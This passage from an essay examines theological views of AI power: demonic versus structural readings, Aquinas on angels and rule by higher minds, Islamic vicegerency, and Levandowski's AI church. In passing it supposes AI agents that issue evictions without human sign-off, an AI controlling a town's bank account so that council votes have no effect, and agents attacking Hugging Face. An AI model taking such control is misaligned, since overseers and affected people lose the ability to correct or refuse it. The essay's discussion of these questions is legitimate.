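Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. People who build a technology they think might take over have good reason for nightmares. The journalist Ezra Klein points out that Roose was trying to make the chatbot behave strangely. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that AI is a tool for collaboration, and that people frighten themselves by describing it as a creature. Shutt replies that a spirit could still use a tool. That is possible, but if a demon could be behind any tool, its presence wouldn't explain anything particular to AI.

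Hearth & Field's *The Prophets* reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. It argues that machines cannot truly govern because they lack intellect and will, then asks who is in control if humans can no longer govern their machines either. The article turns to the Catholic theologian Romano Guardini, who wrote of technology's "demonism". But the question assumes that somebody must be in control. The housing association could issue evictions every week even though no person or spirit had chosen the policy behind them.

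Theologians argued over literal and structural readings long before AI. Pitts describes a dispute between Yoder and John Stott, an English evangelical. Stott held that the New Testament writers believed in personal spirits and that Christians should too. Yoder answered that modern ideas of what is "personal" or "real" do not fit the first century. The Theology of Work Project's *Principalities and Powers* describes dangers in both readings and notes that nobody has adequately explained why structures so often become tyrannical. Belief in demons offers an explanation, but the loan and the instructions explain the housing association's result well enough.

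The two readings also lead to different responses. Someone who blames the structure will rewrite the agents' instructions, while someone who blames a demon will expect the demon to remain after the rewrite and may refuse to use AI at all. A believer can follow the advice in Ephesians 6 to rely on truth, faith and prayer and also read the loan agreement.

### Possession as a comparison

In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan borrows the idea of possession without the demons. Jagannathan starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought that demons, like the angels who did not fall, can move physical objects and influence the human imagination. The second power is more disturbing. If a demon makes us see something that isn't there and we act on it, the act is both "ours and not-ours", because we chose it but the demon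 created the circumstances we thought we were responding to.

Jagannathan doubts that people live under constant demonic attack, but thinks that phones, social media and AI have a similar effect on them. People learn about the world through their senses and by trusting one another, and these technologies get in the way of both. Jagannathan describes the invader as a "faux-intelligence" assembled from badly digested human thoughts. The essay, from September 2025, treats the danger of a powerful, independent AI as interesting mainly to science fiction fans. That became harder to do after AI agents attacked Hugging Face the next summer.

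The comparison fits the chair of the housing association. If she sees the association only through the agents' reports, her votes are not entirely her own, even if no agent means to deceive her. But the comparison makes her sound more helpless than she is. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* handles this better by describing demons as exploiting what people already want to see. If the chair wants to believe that all is well, she has a reason not to visit the flats.

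### Whether the powers excuse the people

An obvious objection to these readings is that they give guilty people an excuse. *Something Happened By Us* (2022), by Jacobs, begins with men who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. One of them wrote from jail about what had happened "to us, around us, and by us". Jacobs grants that such statements are often evasions, but thinks that some express real puzzlement. He describes the demonic as a network, "with or without demons as such", that takes hold of people through social media. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, he adds that we should not think of power's human agents as responsible for it "in any meaningful way", a claim that a company director facing a lawsuit could use as a defence.

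Loftin draws the opposite lesson from Stringfellow, arguing that because everyone has a part in the fallen powers, "Their guilt is our guilt." This view stops people from thinking they are innocent, but it spreads the guilt so widely that a tenant who pays her rent seems to share it with the director who evicts her neighbour.

A better reply is that we can blame a system and still blame the people involved. A court can fine a company for a fatal accident and also send its director to prison. Likewise, in Eden, God sentences both the serpent and the woman it tricked.

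The idea of a power helps explain why a new chair would probably get the same results, since she would inherit the same loan, instructions and agents. How much to blame the old chair depends on what she knew and could have done. Suppose in the second year she voted to let the agents start evictions without the housing manager's signature, because signing them took him two days a month. If he had warned her in writing what would happen, she could hardly blame a power for her vote.

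## Angels as created minds greater than human ones

Jews, Christians and Muslims have long believed in angels, created minds greater than their own. Angels know more than people do, and in many accounts they watch over nations as well as individuals. Anyone who believes in angels therefore cannot say that humans rule the earth because nothing more intelligent exists.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave an unusually detailed account of how humans and angels relate to each other. One of its premises is that higher minds should direct lower ones, which is awkward for anyone who wants humans to stay in charge.

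### What angels know and what they do

Aquinas thought that angels have no bodies and so no senses to learn from. A person who wants to understand horses has to look at some and reason from what she sees. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas calls this step-by-step reasoning discursive and attributes it to the "feebleness" of the human mind's light. An angel that grasps a principle immediately sees everything that follows from it, like a person who could read Euclid's axioms and at once know every theorem.

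According to *Of The Medium Of The Angelic Knowledge*, another part of the same work, God created the angels with the ideas by which they understand things. Higher angels need fewer ideas because each of their ideas covers more. Aquinas compares them to quick students, who "can grasp many things from few", while slower students need every detail explained.

He arranges the angels in nine ranks, following a Greek writer known as Dionysius. The top three (seraphim, cherubim and thrones) learn God's plan directly from God. Of the middle three, the dominations prescribe what others will do, the virtues move the heavens and work miracles, and the powers restrain anything that would disturb the order. The lowest three look after human affairs. Principalities oversee nations, archangels bring messages that concern everyone, and ordinary angels guard individuals.

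In *The guardianship of the good angels*, Aquinas says that every person has a guardian angel from birth until death, whether or not they believe in God. He argues that people need one because they know general moral rules but often apply them badly. According to *The Action Of The Angels On Man*, an angel can strengthen someone's understanding, put images in their imagination and stir up feelings, and the person may never notice. But only God can change the will from within, so people can always refuse.

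### The argument for rule by higher minds

Aquinas argues in chapters 77 to 81 of *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence* that God plans everything himself but uses creatures to carry out the plan. He says that creatures with intellects rule those without, and that lower intellects "must be governed by the higher ones". Human minds are the lowest intellects, and cannot fully know even what is important to them without help from higher spirits.

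Aquinas uses the same reasoning to place animals under humans. He quotes Genesis 1:26 and takes the image of God to be understanding, which animals lack. He also applies the principle among humans, writing, after Aristotle, that people who excel in understanding naturally take control, while those with strong bodies and weak minds seem fitted for service.

Someone could use the principle to argue for government by AI.

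1. Among minds, the higher should govern the lower.
2. Superhuman AI would be a higher mind than any human.
3. So superhuman AI should govern humans.

A believer who says humans may rule cattle because humans are more intelligent cannot easily reject the principle that greater intelligence justifies rule once AI is more intelligent than humans. The problem is smaller on the royal reading of Genesis, in which God appoints humans to rule on his behalf, because God could have chosen them for a reason other than intelligence.

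### Whether AI has an intellect

Jagannathan (2024), in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, gives grounds for rejecting the second step. The essay, which Public Discourse (2024) republished, came out of an undergraduate seminar that read Aquinas on angels before turning to the philosophy of AI. Jagannathan was sceptical about AI but worried that this was only a prejudice in favour of minds like ours. Thinking about angels helps with that worry, because anyone who accepts that a mind could exist without a body needs a better reason than the lack of a body to deny that AI has a mind.

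For Aquinas, a mind has an intellect, which grasps what things are, and a will, which directs it towards goals of its own. Jagannathan argues that a language model has neither. It "merely synthesizes our representations", and its output is no more its own thought than an echo in a cave is the speech of rocks. A chatbot's resemblance to an angel is therefore slight and superficial. It answers almost instantly, and Aquinas thought that angels only imitate the sounds of speech when they address people, but an angel understands what those sounds mean.

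If AI is an instrument that does not know the plan it serves, it belongs near the bottom of Aquinas's order. He writes that instruments "which do not know the plan at all, are simply ruled".

Part of Jagannathan's argument is out of date. Jagannathan writes that nothing a chatbot does is truly discursive, but models now often write out a long series of steps, abandon the ones that fail and try others. That looks more like Aquinas's humans, who reason step by step, than his angels. Jagannathan could reply that this is still imitation, but then no performance would count as evidence of a mind, and the reply would persuade only people who already accept Aquinas's theory.

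Aquinas's example of a ship offers a less vulnerable reply. Navigation directs shipbuilding because the navigator knows what the ship is for. A shipwright may be far better at her craft than the navigator is at his, but she still builds the ship he needs. By this standard, a system that outperformed people at most of the work of running a society would be a higher mind in the relevant sense only if it also knew better than they do what the society is for.

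Haselager's *From Angels to Artificial Agents* describes current AI as combining high levels of some cognitive capacities with "an absence of understanding and sentience". Aquinas had no reason to consider that combination, since in his world anything able to organise a city would have understood what it was doing. If Haselager is right, AI has no claim to rule under Aquinas's principle, but it might rule anyway. Aquinas says that whoever gives advice in a sense governs the person who takes it, so a mayor who followed an AI's advice on every question would in that sense be governed by it, even though it understood none of the questions.

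### Whether God sent it

Angels have their authority because God sends them. The New Testament letter to the Hebrews calls them "ministering spirits sent to serve" people who will inherit salvation (*Hebrews*, on the US Catholic bishops' website, USCCB). The companies that make AI do not usually claim that God sent it.

This reply is better than it first appears, because Aquinas's argument has a gap that only a commission from God can fill. In chapter 79 he argues that higher minds are "capable of ruling" lower ones and concludes that they do rule them, which does not follow from ability alone. But in chapter 78 he had said that when God gives a creature a power, he also directs it towards what the power is for. So an angel receives both its ability to rule and its assignment from God. AI gets its abilities from developers, so those abilities could show at most what the developers wanted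 it to do.

A believer cannot infer from AI's success in gaining power that God wanted it to govern. A defender of AI rule might argue that AI's abilities ultimately come from God, who works through secondary causes, including software engineers. But a burglar's skill with locks comes from God in the same sense. Aquinas also allows that a fool, or a man who "usurps dominion for himself by bodily strength", may come to power with God's permission, and he still calls this disorder.

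### Whether being better is enough

Demons are a problem for the first step of the argument. Aquinas holds that fallen angels kept their natural knowledge and are never mistaken about the natural properties of things. They go wrong about what God may do beyond nature, so a demon looking at a dead man may suppose that he will not rise again. A demon would probably give excellent practical advice, but nobody ought to let one govern. Secular writers make a similar point with the orthogonality thesis, which treats an agent's intelligence and its goals as separate.

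A ruler needs goodness as well as intelligence. In *Whether in the state of innocence man would have been master*, Aquinas asks whether some people would have governed others if Adam had never sinned. He thinks they would, because a society needs someone to look after the common good. A governor of free people directs them towards their own good or the common good, unlike a master, who uses slaves for his own purposes. Aquinas adds that one person's greater knowledge and virtue would have been fitting only if they benefited others.

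That rules out an AI that governed for its owners' profit, but not one that was wise, good and devoted to everybody's welfare. Aquinas's remarks about clever people taking control would even count in favour of such an AI.

*Whether men are taken up into the angelic orders* argues that God's grace can raise humans to the same glory as angels of any rank. Yet the saints do not normally administer human affairs, which remains the angels' work. Even in heaven, then, high standing does not by itself bring the authority to govern.

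In Aquinas's account, the angels called principalities instruct the leaders of nations about how to govern but do not replace them. He holds that higher minds have directed humans since Adam, yet there are still human kings and judges. Someone who accepted the whole argument for AI rule would therefore have a precedent only for AI that informs and persuades people who remain free to refuse.

If an AI system drafts a town's budget and the councillors vote on it, they are in roughly the position of a king instructed by an angel of the order of principalities. If the AI also controls the town's bank account and pays only for what it has recommended, the councillors' vote to keep a library open has no effect unless the AI recommended funding it. No guardian angel in Aquinas has that kind of control over anyone.

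### Angels who objected to humans

In Jewish stories, the angels mostly have a low opinion of humans. In Genesis Rabbah 8:5, they split into parties when God is about to create Adam. Kindness and Righteousness are in favour. Truth objects that humans will be full of lies, and Peace objects that they will be full of quarrels. God throws Truth to the ground. In Rabbi Huna's ending, God makes Adam while the angels are still arguing and tells them there is nothing left to discuss.

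The Babylonian Talmud has a harsher version (Sanhedrin 38b). God asks one company of angels whether to make humans. They ask what humans will do, and when he tells them, they advise against it. He burns them up, and does the same to a second company. The third company says that the world is his to do with as he likes. After the Flood and Babel, the angels ask God whether the first objectors were right after all. He answers with a verse from Isaiah promising to carry his people into old age, and does not say that the objectors were wrong.

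In Genesis Rabbah the angels foresee human behaviour quite accurately, and in the Talmud God tells them about it, but in both stories he makes humans anyway. A modern reader could likewise argue that if an AI correctly predicted that people would go on governing badly, its prediction would be useful but would not settle whether they should govern. The stories are less help in explaining why people should govern, since God overrules the angels' objections without answering them.

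Another passage, Genesis Rabbah 17:4, does offer a reason. God tells the angels that Adam is wiser than they are and shows them the animals, which Adam can name and they cannot. This contradicts Aquinas. It is also a risky argument today because it makes human standing depend on winning a contest, and software that identifies species from photographs can already name more animals than most people can.

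In the Latin version of the "Life of Adam and Eve", a retelling of Genesis perhaps from the first few centuries AD, Satan tells Adam why he hates him. When God made Adam, the archangel Michael ordered the angels to honour him as the image of God. Satan refused because he was older than Adam and superior to him, and thought Adam should honour him instead. God expelled Satan from heaven, and he took revenge by deceiving Eve. The Qur'an has a related story about Iblis.

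Satan argues from excellence, and the story does not dispute his claim to be the superior creature. Michael orders him to honour Adam because Adam is the image of God, much as a soldier salutes even a badly carved statue of the king. That fits the view that humans hold their office by appointment. However, Satan's being the villain does not make his argument wrong, and the book is outside the Jewish Bible and the main Christian ones. It also gives Adam no authority over angels, who are told only to honour him.

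### The world to come and the courts of Corinth

The New Testament puts humans above angels in the end. The second chapter of Hebrews quotes Psalm 8 as placing humans "for a little while lower than the angels", which makes the difference in rank temporary. In the USCCB translation, the writer says that it was not to angels that God "subjected the world to come". He admits that humans do not visibly rule all things at present, but says that Christians do see Jesus, crowned after his suffering.

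This promise is about the future, so it gives limited protection against AI rule now. A Christian could believe it and still accept government by AI until the world to come arrives, as the child heir in Galatians accepts guardians until he comes of age. The cases differ, though, because the heir's father chose the guardians and set the date when their authority would end.

Paul draws a more practical conclusion when he addresses Christians in Corinth who were suing one another in Roman courts. In USCCB's *1 Corinthians*, he asks, "Do you not know that we will judge angels?" and then asks whether none of them is wise enough to settle a case between believers.

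Interpreters disagree about what judging angels means. An article from the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, describes four readings. In the first, believers condemn the wicked only by the example of their faith. In the second, they take part only through their union with Christ, who does the judging. The article favours the third, in which God delegates real authority to believers. In the fourth, from the scholars Oscar Cullmann and Michael Heiser, God once assigned the nations to heavenly beings, who ruled unjustly, and in Heiser's words "believers will displace the divine beings who presently dominate the nations".

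On that reading, humans have already lived under superhuman rulers, who had a commission from God and abused it. A commission would then not guarantee good government, though God could take it back. The evidence for this reading is uncertain because one of its main texts, Deuteronomy 32:8, has "sons of God" in some ancient copies and "sons of Israel" in others.

Paul's advice works on any reading that gives believers an active part in judging angels. He thinks that people with such a future should already be settling their own disputes, and he would rather they put up with an injustice than take a fellow believer before outsiders. He never claims that the Corinthians would judge better than the Roman courts. Suppose two church members disagree about who should pay £4,000 to repair a leaking roof, and an AI arbitrator could give them a fair answer in a minute. The passage does not forbid using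 the AI, since Paul's main complaint is that the judges are unbelievers. But it does suggest that a community may have good reason to keep judging for itself even if someone else would do it better.

### Minds that humans made

Humans did not make the angels or decide how many there should be. The old texts therefore discuss how people should live with higher minds that God has already created, but not whether people should create such minds. A company that built a mind greater than its engineers' would be responsible for that mind's existence, as God is for the angels'. Aquinas's ranking of the angels offers no guidance on whether to build such a mind, or on whom to blame if it turns out to be a bad one.

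People also cannot inspect how an angel works or retrain one that gives bad advice. They can at most test what it says. Paul tells the Galatians to reject even an angel from heaven if it preaches a different gospel from the one they have heard. Beyond that, believers rely on God, who made the good angels and sent them. Aquinas can therefore accept a guardian angel who influences people without their noticing, although the same behaviour in a chatbot would be a reason to withdraw it.

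Developers can test a model thousands of times, study its inner workings to some extent, retrain it and shut it down. They need these checks more than anyone dealing with an angel does, because they have no assurance from God that the model is good. If they could no longer use these checks, humans would be as unable to correct AI as they are to correct an angel, and the public would have to rely solely on the company's claims about its character.

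## Islamic vicegerency and the trust humans accepted

The Qur'an also has angels who object to humans, but it contains no command like the one in Genesis to subdue the earth and rule the animals. Muslim writers on human authority rely instead on the ideas of the khalifa, a deputy or successor whom God places on earth, and the amana, a trust that humans accepted. They disagree about what each word means, and therefore about what superhuman AI could take from humans.

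### The khalifa, the names and the trust

In Quran 2:30, God tells the angels that he will place a khalifa on earth. They ask why he would put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him. He replies that he knows what they do not. He teaches Adam the names of all things and challenges the angels to supply them. They admit that they know only what he has taught them, and Adam tells them the names.

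God then orders the angels to bow to Adam. All obey except Iblis, whom Muslims identify with Satan. In 7:12 Iblis says he is better than Adam, because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. God banishes him.

The word khalifa appears again in 38:26, where God gives the title to King David, orders him to judge people justly and warns him not to follow his own desires. Just before this, a man with only one ewe complains to David that his brother, who has ninety-nine, has demanded it. David condemns the brother, and the text does not record him hearing the brother's side first. David then realises that God has been testing him, and asks for forgiveness.

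In Qur'an 33:72, God says that he offered a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refused it out of fear. Humans accepted it, and God calls them unjust and ignorant. Classical scholars disagreed about what the trust was, according to islam.wiki's *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, which presents the ideas of the Sudanese philosopher Ja'far Sheikh Idris (1931–2025). Some took it to be the duty to worship and obey God, others the power to choose between right and wrong, and others responsibility for the world as a whole. Unlike in Genesis, where God gives humans dominion without asking whether they want it, humans in the Qur'an accept the trust, so they would break a commitment by giving it up.

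### Deputy or successor

The English word "caliph", for the rulers who succeeded Muhammad, comes from khalifa, which the commentary *Tazkirul Quran* explains literally means someone who takes another's place. Muslims have disagreed about whose place humans take. One old answer is that humans replaced other creatures who lived on earth before Adam, which would explain how the angels could predict bloodshed. Another is that each human generation succeeds the last. Rabbani, a modern scholar, cites the medieval commentator Ibn Kathir for this view, and it appears in the QuranEnc translation of the verse, in which God places "generations after generations on earth". A third answer is that humans are God's deputies and act on his behalf.

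The deputy reading is closest to the royal reading of Genesis, but some Muslims have thought it blasphemous because only someone who has died or gone away needs a stand-in, and God has done neither. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Taymiyya called it polytheism to ascribe a khalifa to God, according to Dar's (2024) review of the fullest recent study of the question, Lazhar (2023), *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture*. Lazhar defends the deputy reading, arguing that Ibn Taymiyya was attacking pantheists, who blurred the difference between God and humans, and not every commentator who called humans God's deputies.

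Other critics argue that two reformers, Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida, invented the deputy reading around 1900. According to another review (Berriah, 2024), Lazhar answers them with sayings attributed to Muhammad, his companions and the generation after them. These sayings show that the idea is old, though how old depends on whether the attributions are sound.

Lazhar agrees that the prominence of vicegerency is modern. Medieval scholars often mentioned that humans were vicegerents, but they seldom examined the idea and mostly used khalifa for a political office. Earlier changes had raised separate legal questions for Muslims, but Europe then confronted them with whole systems of thought. Reformers wanted an Islamic account of what humans are for, to set against Western materialism, and they found it in vicegerency. Lazhar complains that most of them stayed close to the materialism they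 opposed, because they defined vicegerency as settling the earth and using its resources. He argues that nobody can do this on God's behalf, because God does not use the earth's resources. He instead defines vicegerency as acting for God to preserve the balance that God established in the soul, society and nature, and to restore it where it fails.

Afif and Setiawan (2026) argue in *Eco-Relational Khalīfah* that early commentators read authority into the word *khalīfah* while the caliphs were building their power. In their account, this was the authority of some people over others, and it did not widen into human rule over the rest of creation until the late nineteenth century. Afif and Setiawan blame the wider claim for encouraging people to exploit nature, but Murad notes in *Vicegerency and Nature* that Muslim environmentalists have made vicegerency a slogan. Saleem, in *The Baseless Doctrine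 of Vicegerency of Man*, rejects the doctrine but concedes that Muslim political thought has long rested on it.

The definition of vicegerency affects what AI could displace. If vicegerency meant using the earth's resources, an AI that ran mines and farms better than people would have taken over most of it. On Lazhar's definition, that work was not the purpose of vicegerency. He would have more reason to worry about an AI that kept millions of people anxious or set them against one another, even if it never governed anybody.

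The idea that humans replaced earlier creatures is the least comfortable for anyone who hopes that humans will stay in charge, because it suggests that humans might be replaced too. In 35:16 God says that he could remove people and bring a new creation. Even if someone interprets AI as that creation, God is the one who acts in both this verse and 2:30. Adam's predecessors did not make him, so the passages give AI developers no authority to choose humanity's successor.

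### Whether humans can lose the trust

Idris, as islam.wiki presents him, objects to treating humans as sovereigns, who own what they rule and answer to nobody. A trustee looks after someone else's property on the owner's terms, must account for it, and can be dismissed. People who betray the trust therefore forfeit their standing as trustees, which would make human authority much less secure than a permanent appointment.

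In the next verse, 33:73, God speaks of punishing hypocrites and idolaters and of turning in mercy to believers, but not of taking the trust back or giving it to anyone else. The verse therefore does not quite support the idea that humans could lose the trust. The passage clearly teaches only that they are accountable for it. The historian Ibn Khaldun treats vicegerency as a fact of human existence and not a task. On that view, people could hardly lose it by performing badly.

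Even if humans can forfeit the trust, AI would not gain it as a result. The same is true of a Muslim charitable endowment, or waqf. If a merchant leaves twelve shops to fund a free clinic and the trustee neglects them until four stand empty, a judge may dismiss him and appoint someone else. A neighbour who rents out the empty shops and gives the clinic the money has done some good, but she has not become the trustee, and the judge may ask her to leave. AI that took over a badly run country would be in the neighbour's position. Even if the people it replaced deserved to lose office, it would still need an appointment, which nobody had given it.

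### Whether humans can hand it over

The trustee of the twelve shops may hire a bookkeeper, and he may use AI to value the shops. According to Islam.wiki, trustees have considerable discretion within the terms of the trust. But if the merchant's deed reserves one shop for a widow at half rent, the trustee cannot let the software charge her full rent, even if the extra money would pay for more medicine. He also cannot escape blame for the software's decisions by saying he never read them.

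*The Fire of AI*, an essay in the British magazine *Critical Muslim*, argues that the danger of AI is that "it will erode stewardship itself", not that it will overthrow humanity. People hand decisions to a system and gradually stop feeling responsible for them. One example is a young preacher in Cairo who admitted that he studied a video platform's algorithm more than the circumstances in which the Qur'an was revealed, because the algorithm "decides what people need to hear". He still writes and delivers his sermons, but he has voluntarily let a company's software determine their subjects. Preachers were tempted to seek large audiences long before algorithms existed, but the software measures the audience's reaction to every sentence.

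The essay also argues that an AI judge might be consistent but would remove the possibility of mercy. David is a good test of this because his faults were those of a human judge. A machine has none of the desires God warned him about, and a programmer could easily require it to hear both sides. A consistent judge would have been better for the man with ninety-nine ewes. But God adds in 38:26 that those who stray from his path will suffer for forgetting the Day of Reckoning, when he will judge everyone. David, unlike a machine, has to answer for his verdicts. An AI assistant that told David to hear the other brother would have served him well, provided that David still gave the verdict himself and could be merciful.

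*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), by a scholar at the American University of Sharjah, grounds this distinction in classical Islamic theology. It draws mainly on the Mu'tazilites, an early school that stressed reason and free will. Theologians called a human being *mukallaf*, a subject who bears obligations because they have reason and intention. Only such a subject's acts have moral weight. The article accepts that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but denies that AI has knowledge or agency in this sense, because it has no soul, spirit or intention. It also warns of a "slow erosion of responsibility" as people delegate their thinking too gradually to notice.

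If that is right, people keep their obligations even when they hand over the work, much as the Protestant critics of abdication hold. The Qur'an's image of a trust adds a reason for people to keep their skills. A trustee must be able to give the property back in good order, so a health minister who used AI to run hospitals should make sure some staff could still run them without it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, Abdelnour (2025) uses daily prayer as an example of how performing a task well does not by itself qualify a machine for an office. A machine could recite the prayers without a mistake, but it could not lead them, because leading prayer requires intention and reverence. For similar reasons, it can search the texts scholars rely on but cannot issue authoritative religious rulings. This argument works best for worship, where the state of mind is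 part of the act. It is harder to extend to running a water supply, because people can drink the water regardless of the intentions of whoever cleaned it.

In *Conscience after Code*, Rehman and Khalid (2026) are more concerned with the people who supervise AI. They argue that laws and audits regulate what others can see, but taqwa, the awareness of God, also restrains people when nobody is watching. An engineer with taqwa would report a worrying test result that no auditor would have found. Rehman and Khalid do not want to replace regulation, and they conclude that AI "cannot inherit moral authority". Their remedy depends on people of conscience being in a position to act, and if the company has automated the testing, there may be no engineer to see the result.

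Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, would stop the handover earlier. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, he wants individuals and communities to keep the option of refusing AI without being disadvantaged for it. He never mentions the khalifa or the trust, but Qur'an 33:72 offers him some support, since the mountains declined the trust and God does not reproach them for it. The condition about disadvantage is demanding. If a bank closes its branches because most customers use its AI, a customer who refuses the AI has to travel further unless someone pays to keep a branch open for her.

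Chaudhary takes his warnings from the Qur'an's stories about Moses. Pharaoh's sorcerers made ropes and staffs look like living snakes, which helped convince people of his power. Chaudhary compares them to AI researchers, whose systems seem to have minds and so add to the power of the companies that own them. He also recalls al-Samiri, who persuaded Moses's people to melt their gold into a lowing calf, which they worshipped. He thinks companies now melt down humanity's books and pictures to make language models that some people revere. In both stories, people submit to other people through an object. The comparison is weaker for AI agents that act without their owners' approval, because the calf could only make a sound. Chaudhary also leaves out the second half of the sorcerers' story. When Moses's staff swallows theirs, they are the first to see that his is no trick, and they defy Pharaoh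 at the risk of their lives. They are a precedent for researchers who publicly contradict their employers' claims about AI.

Muslim scholars differ over how alarming this is. Abdelnour contrasts Chaudhary's fear that people will rely on algorithms where they should rely on God with the work of Shoaib Malik of Edinburgh University, who has considered whether an "iMufti", an AI adviser on Islamic law, might enrich the legal tradition. Abdelnour seeks a middle position. He thinks that fears of AI as a rival god mostly come from misunderstanding, but that people who trusted its verdicts on their destiny could fall into what the medieval theologian al-Ghazali called hidden idolatry.

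### Knowledge or appointment

When God answers the angels by showing what Adam knows, he seems to base humans' position on knowledge. Modern writers often do the same. *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, published in the journal of Diyanet, Turkey's religious directorate, ranks humans above most creatures because of "their intelligence and will". On this reasoning, a machine that knew more than humans would threaten their rank.

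In *Answering Divine Love* (2023), Yusuf Çelik notes that the angels were the first to ask what makes humans special, and that premodern Sunni commentators pointed to knowledge and stewardship. He calls both answers "brittle" and expects neither to distinguish humans once artificial superintelligence exists. He looks for a sturdier answer in the mystic Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1240). On this account, humans can answer God's love through their own fragility and need, and by imitating those of his virtues that defy calculation. Forgiving a debt that the debtor could easily pay would be an example of such a virtue. Çelik thinks that AI already responds to God's love in part but would have far to go before it could do so as fully as humans, a possibility he does not entirely rule out.

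This protects something that believers value, but it gives up stewardship too quickly. Çelik treats stewardship as a distinction that humans would lose once something else did it better. In chapter 2 of the Qur'an, however, God announces the khalifa before teaching Adam anything, so Adam did not earn the role by outperforming the angels. Both Adam and the angels know only what God has taught them, and God chose to teach Adam.

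Lazhar would object that this makes knowledge matter too little. He reads the scene as God's proof to the angels that humans are suited to vicegerency, because they can name things and act on them. This reading is reasonable, and it implies that humans who forgot how to do anything would be poor vicegerents. But vicegerency could require knowledge without knowledge alone being enough to claim it.

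The names may also have little to do with general knowledge. *Adam and the names*, an article from 2024, argues that Western scholars have wrongly connected the scene with Genesis 2, where Adam names the animals. It revives a suggestion of early Muslim commentators that God introduced Adam to his descendants. The scene would then answer the angels' complaint that humans would shed blood, by showing that there would be good people too, which a large vocabulary could not show. If this reading is right, an AI that could name every object on earth would not have matched Adam, because the names showed what sort of people humans could become.

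The theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) separated rank from office. Malik (2025), in *Houston, al-Rāzī Has a Problem*, explains that most scholars of al-Razi's school ranked prophets and righteous people above angels, and cited Adam's vicegerency as evidence. Al-Razi disagreed in his last major work, arguing that Adam was vicegerent (khalifa) only on earth, which is a small part of creation. In his view, Adam surpassed only the earthly angels in knowledge, and only they bowed to him, while the angels of heaven remained his superiors.

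Al-Razi also answered the claim that human worship is worth more because it takes more effort. He observed that a baker works hard for food that a king gets without trouble, yet nobody ranks the baker above the king. The same objection applies to the hope that human work will always outrank a machine's because humans struggle over it.

Al-Razi had favoured humans in an earlier book and hesitated in another, and several later theologians declined to rank humans and angels. But whether or not he was right about angels, his mature view shows that a Muslim can accept that greater minds exist and still hold that God put humans in charge of the earth. Malik uses it to argue that extraterrestrials might outrank humans. Al-Razi ranks beings by qualities that include knowledge and freedom from bodily needs, which AI might have, but also constant worship and nearness to God. Superhuman AI would therefore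 not automatically rank above humans, and even if it did, humans would still be responsible for the earth.

### Iblis and the claim of better make

Iblis argues that he should not bow to Adam because he is made of fire and Adam of clay, and fire is better. An early Muslim saying calls him the first to reason by analogy, meaning that he put his own inference above a direct command. Satan gives a similar excuse in the "Life of Adam and Eve."

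Several Muslim writers compare AI to Iblis, or Satan. Critical Muslim likens circuits "pulsing with light" to the fire he was made from, and imagines machines as confident as he was that they are better than humans. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, by a Moroccan-American emeritus professor, goes much further. It argues that God chose creatures of mud as his vicegerents, and that the machines meant to displace them are like Iblis, who refused to bow. It quotes people who expect machines to replace humans, including Elon Musk, who called humanity a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", and traces their hopes to medieval Christians who thought technology could win back what Adam lost.

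This is the plainest charge of usurpation by any of the Muslim writers, but it is overstated. The article is wrong that all developers designed AI to eradicate human values, and its quotations from a few enthusiasts cannot show that they did. It also compares the wrong party to Iblis. A language model has not refused an order from God, and it generates claims about silicon only if someone trains or prompts it to. Someone who argues that machines should take over because they think faster, never tire and do not die is reasoning like Iblis. Machines may have all of those advantages. Iblis's mistake was thinking that better material released him from a command. He need not have been wrong about fire, since on al-Razi's account the highest angels are better than Adam.

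The story is just as much a problem for some defenders of humanity. A believer who says that AI could never hold authority because it is only silicon, while humans are flesh and blood, is judging worth by material, as Iblis did. God rejected that reasoning, and it is no better when a different material is called superior. A stronger argument is that God entrusted the earth to humans and will hold them to account for it.

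Iblis, or Satan, never governs anyone after his fall. God lets him tempt people until the Day of Judgment, and in Qur'an 14:22 he tells his followers that he had no power over them except to call them, so they should blame themselves for answering. The makers of an AI adviser might say the same to a government that followed its advice and met with disaster. They would be partly right, since the ministers could have refused. But God has already condemned Satan too when he makes this speech, which suggests that the ministers' responsibility would not clear the makers of theirs.

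## Movements that welcome rule by AI

Some people would be glad to see AI govern, but few of them belong to any organisation. The best-known church with that aim may never have had much of a congregation. The hope seems more common among people who work on AI. Their arguments are mostly secular, though several use the word "God" for the system they have in mind.

### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered a religious organisation called Way of the Future in 2015. Few people knew of it until Wired magazine reported on it two years later. An article from the University of Chicago Divinity School quotes the filing, which commits the church to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping that Godhead. Levandowski was to lead the church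 as its dean.

The church's website was more direct about who would rule. A forum post from the time, *Ex Google exec is starting his own A.I. church*, quotes its promise of a peaceful change in "who is in charge of the planet", in which the people who run it now would share government with machines. In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk to a Catholic gathering in Stuttgart, Wendland (2022) adds that members planned to worship the AI but also to make clear to it that they had built it and expected some gratitude, whereas Christians thank God for making them.

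The church's AI god did not exist yet and had given no orders, so the church provides no evidence of how people would behave under an AI they worshipped.

Anthony Levandowski's AI church closed at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski gave about $175,000 to the legal fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. According to The Independent, he did not explain why he closed the church.

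In November 2023 Anthony Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving his AI church with "a couple thousand people". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes his description of AI systems as "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything". His practical aims sounded more modest than before. In Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he asks how someone in rural America relates to AI and what it means for their job, and he offers the church as a way to help such people.

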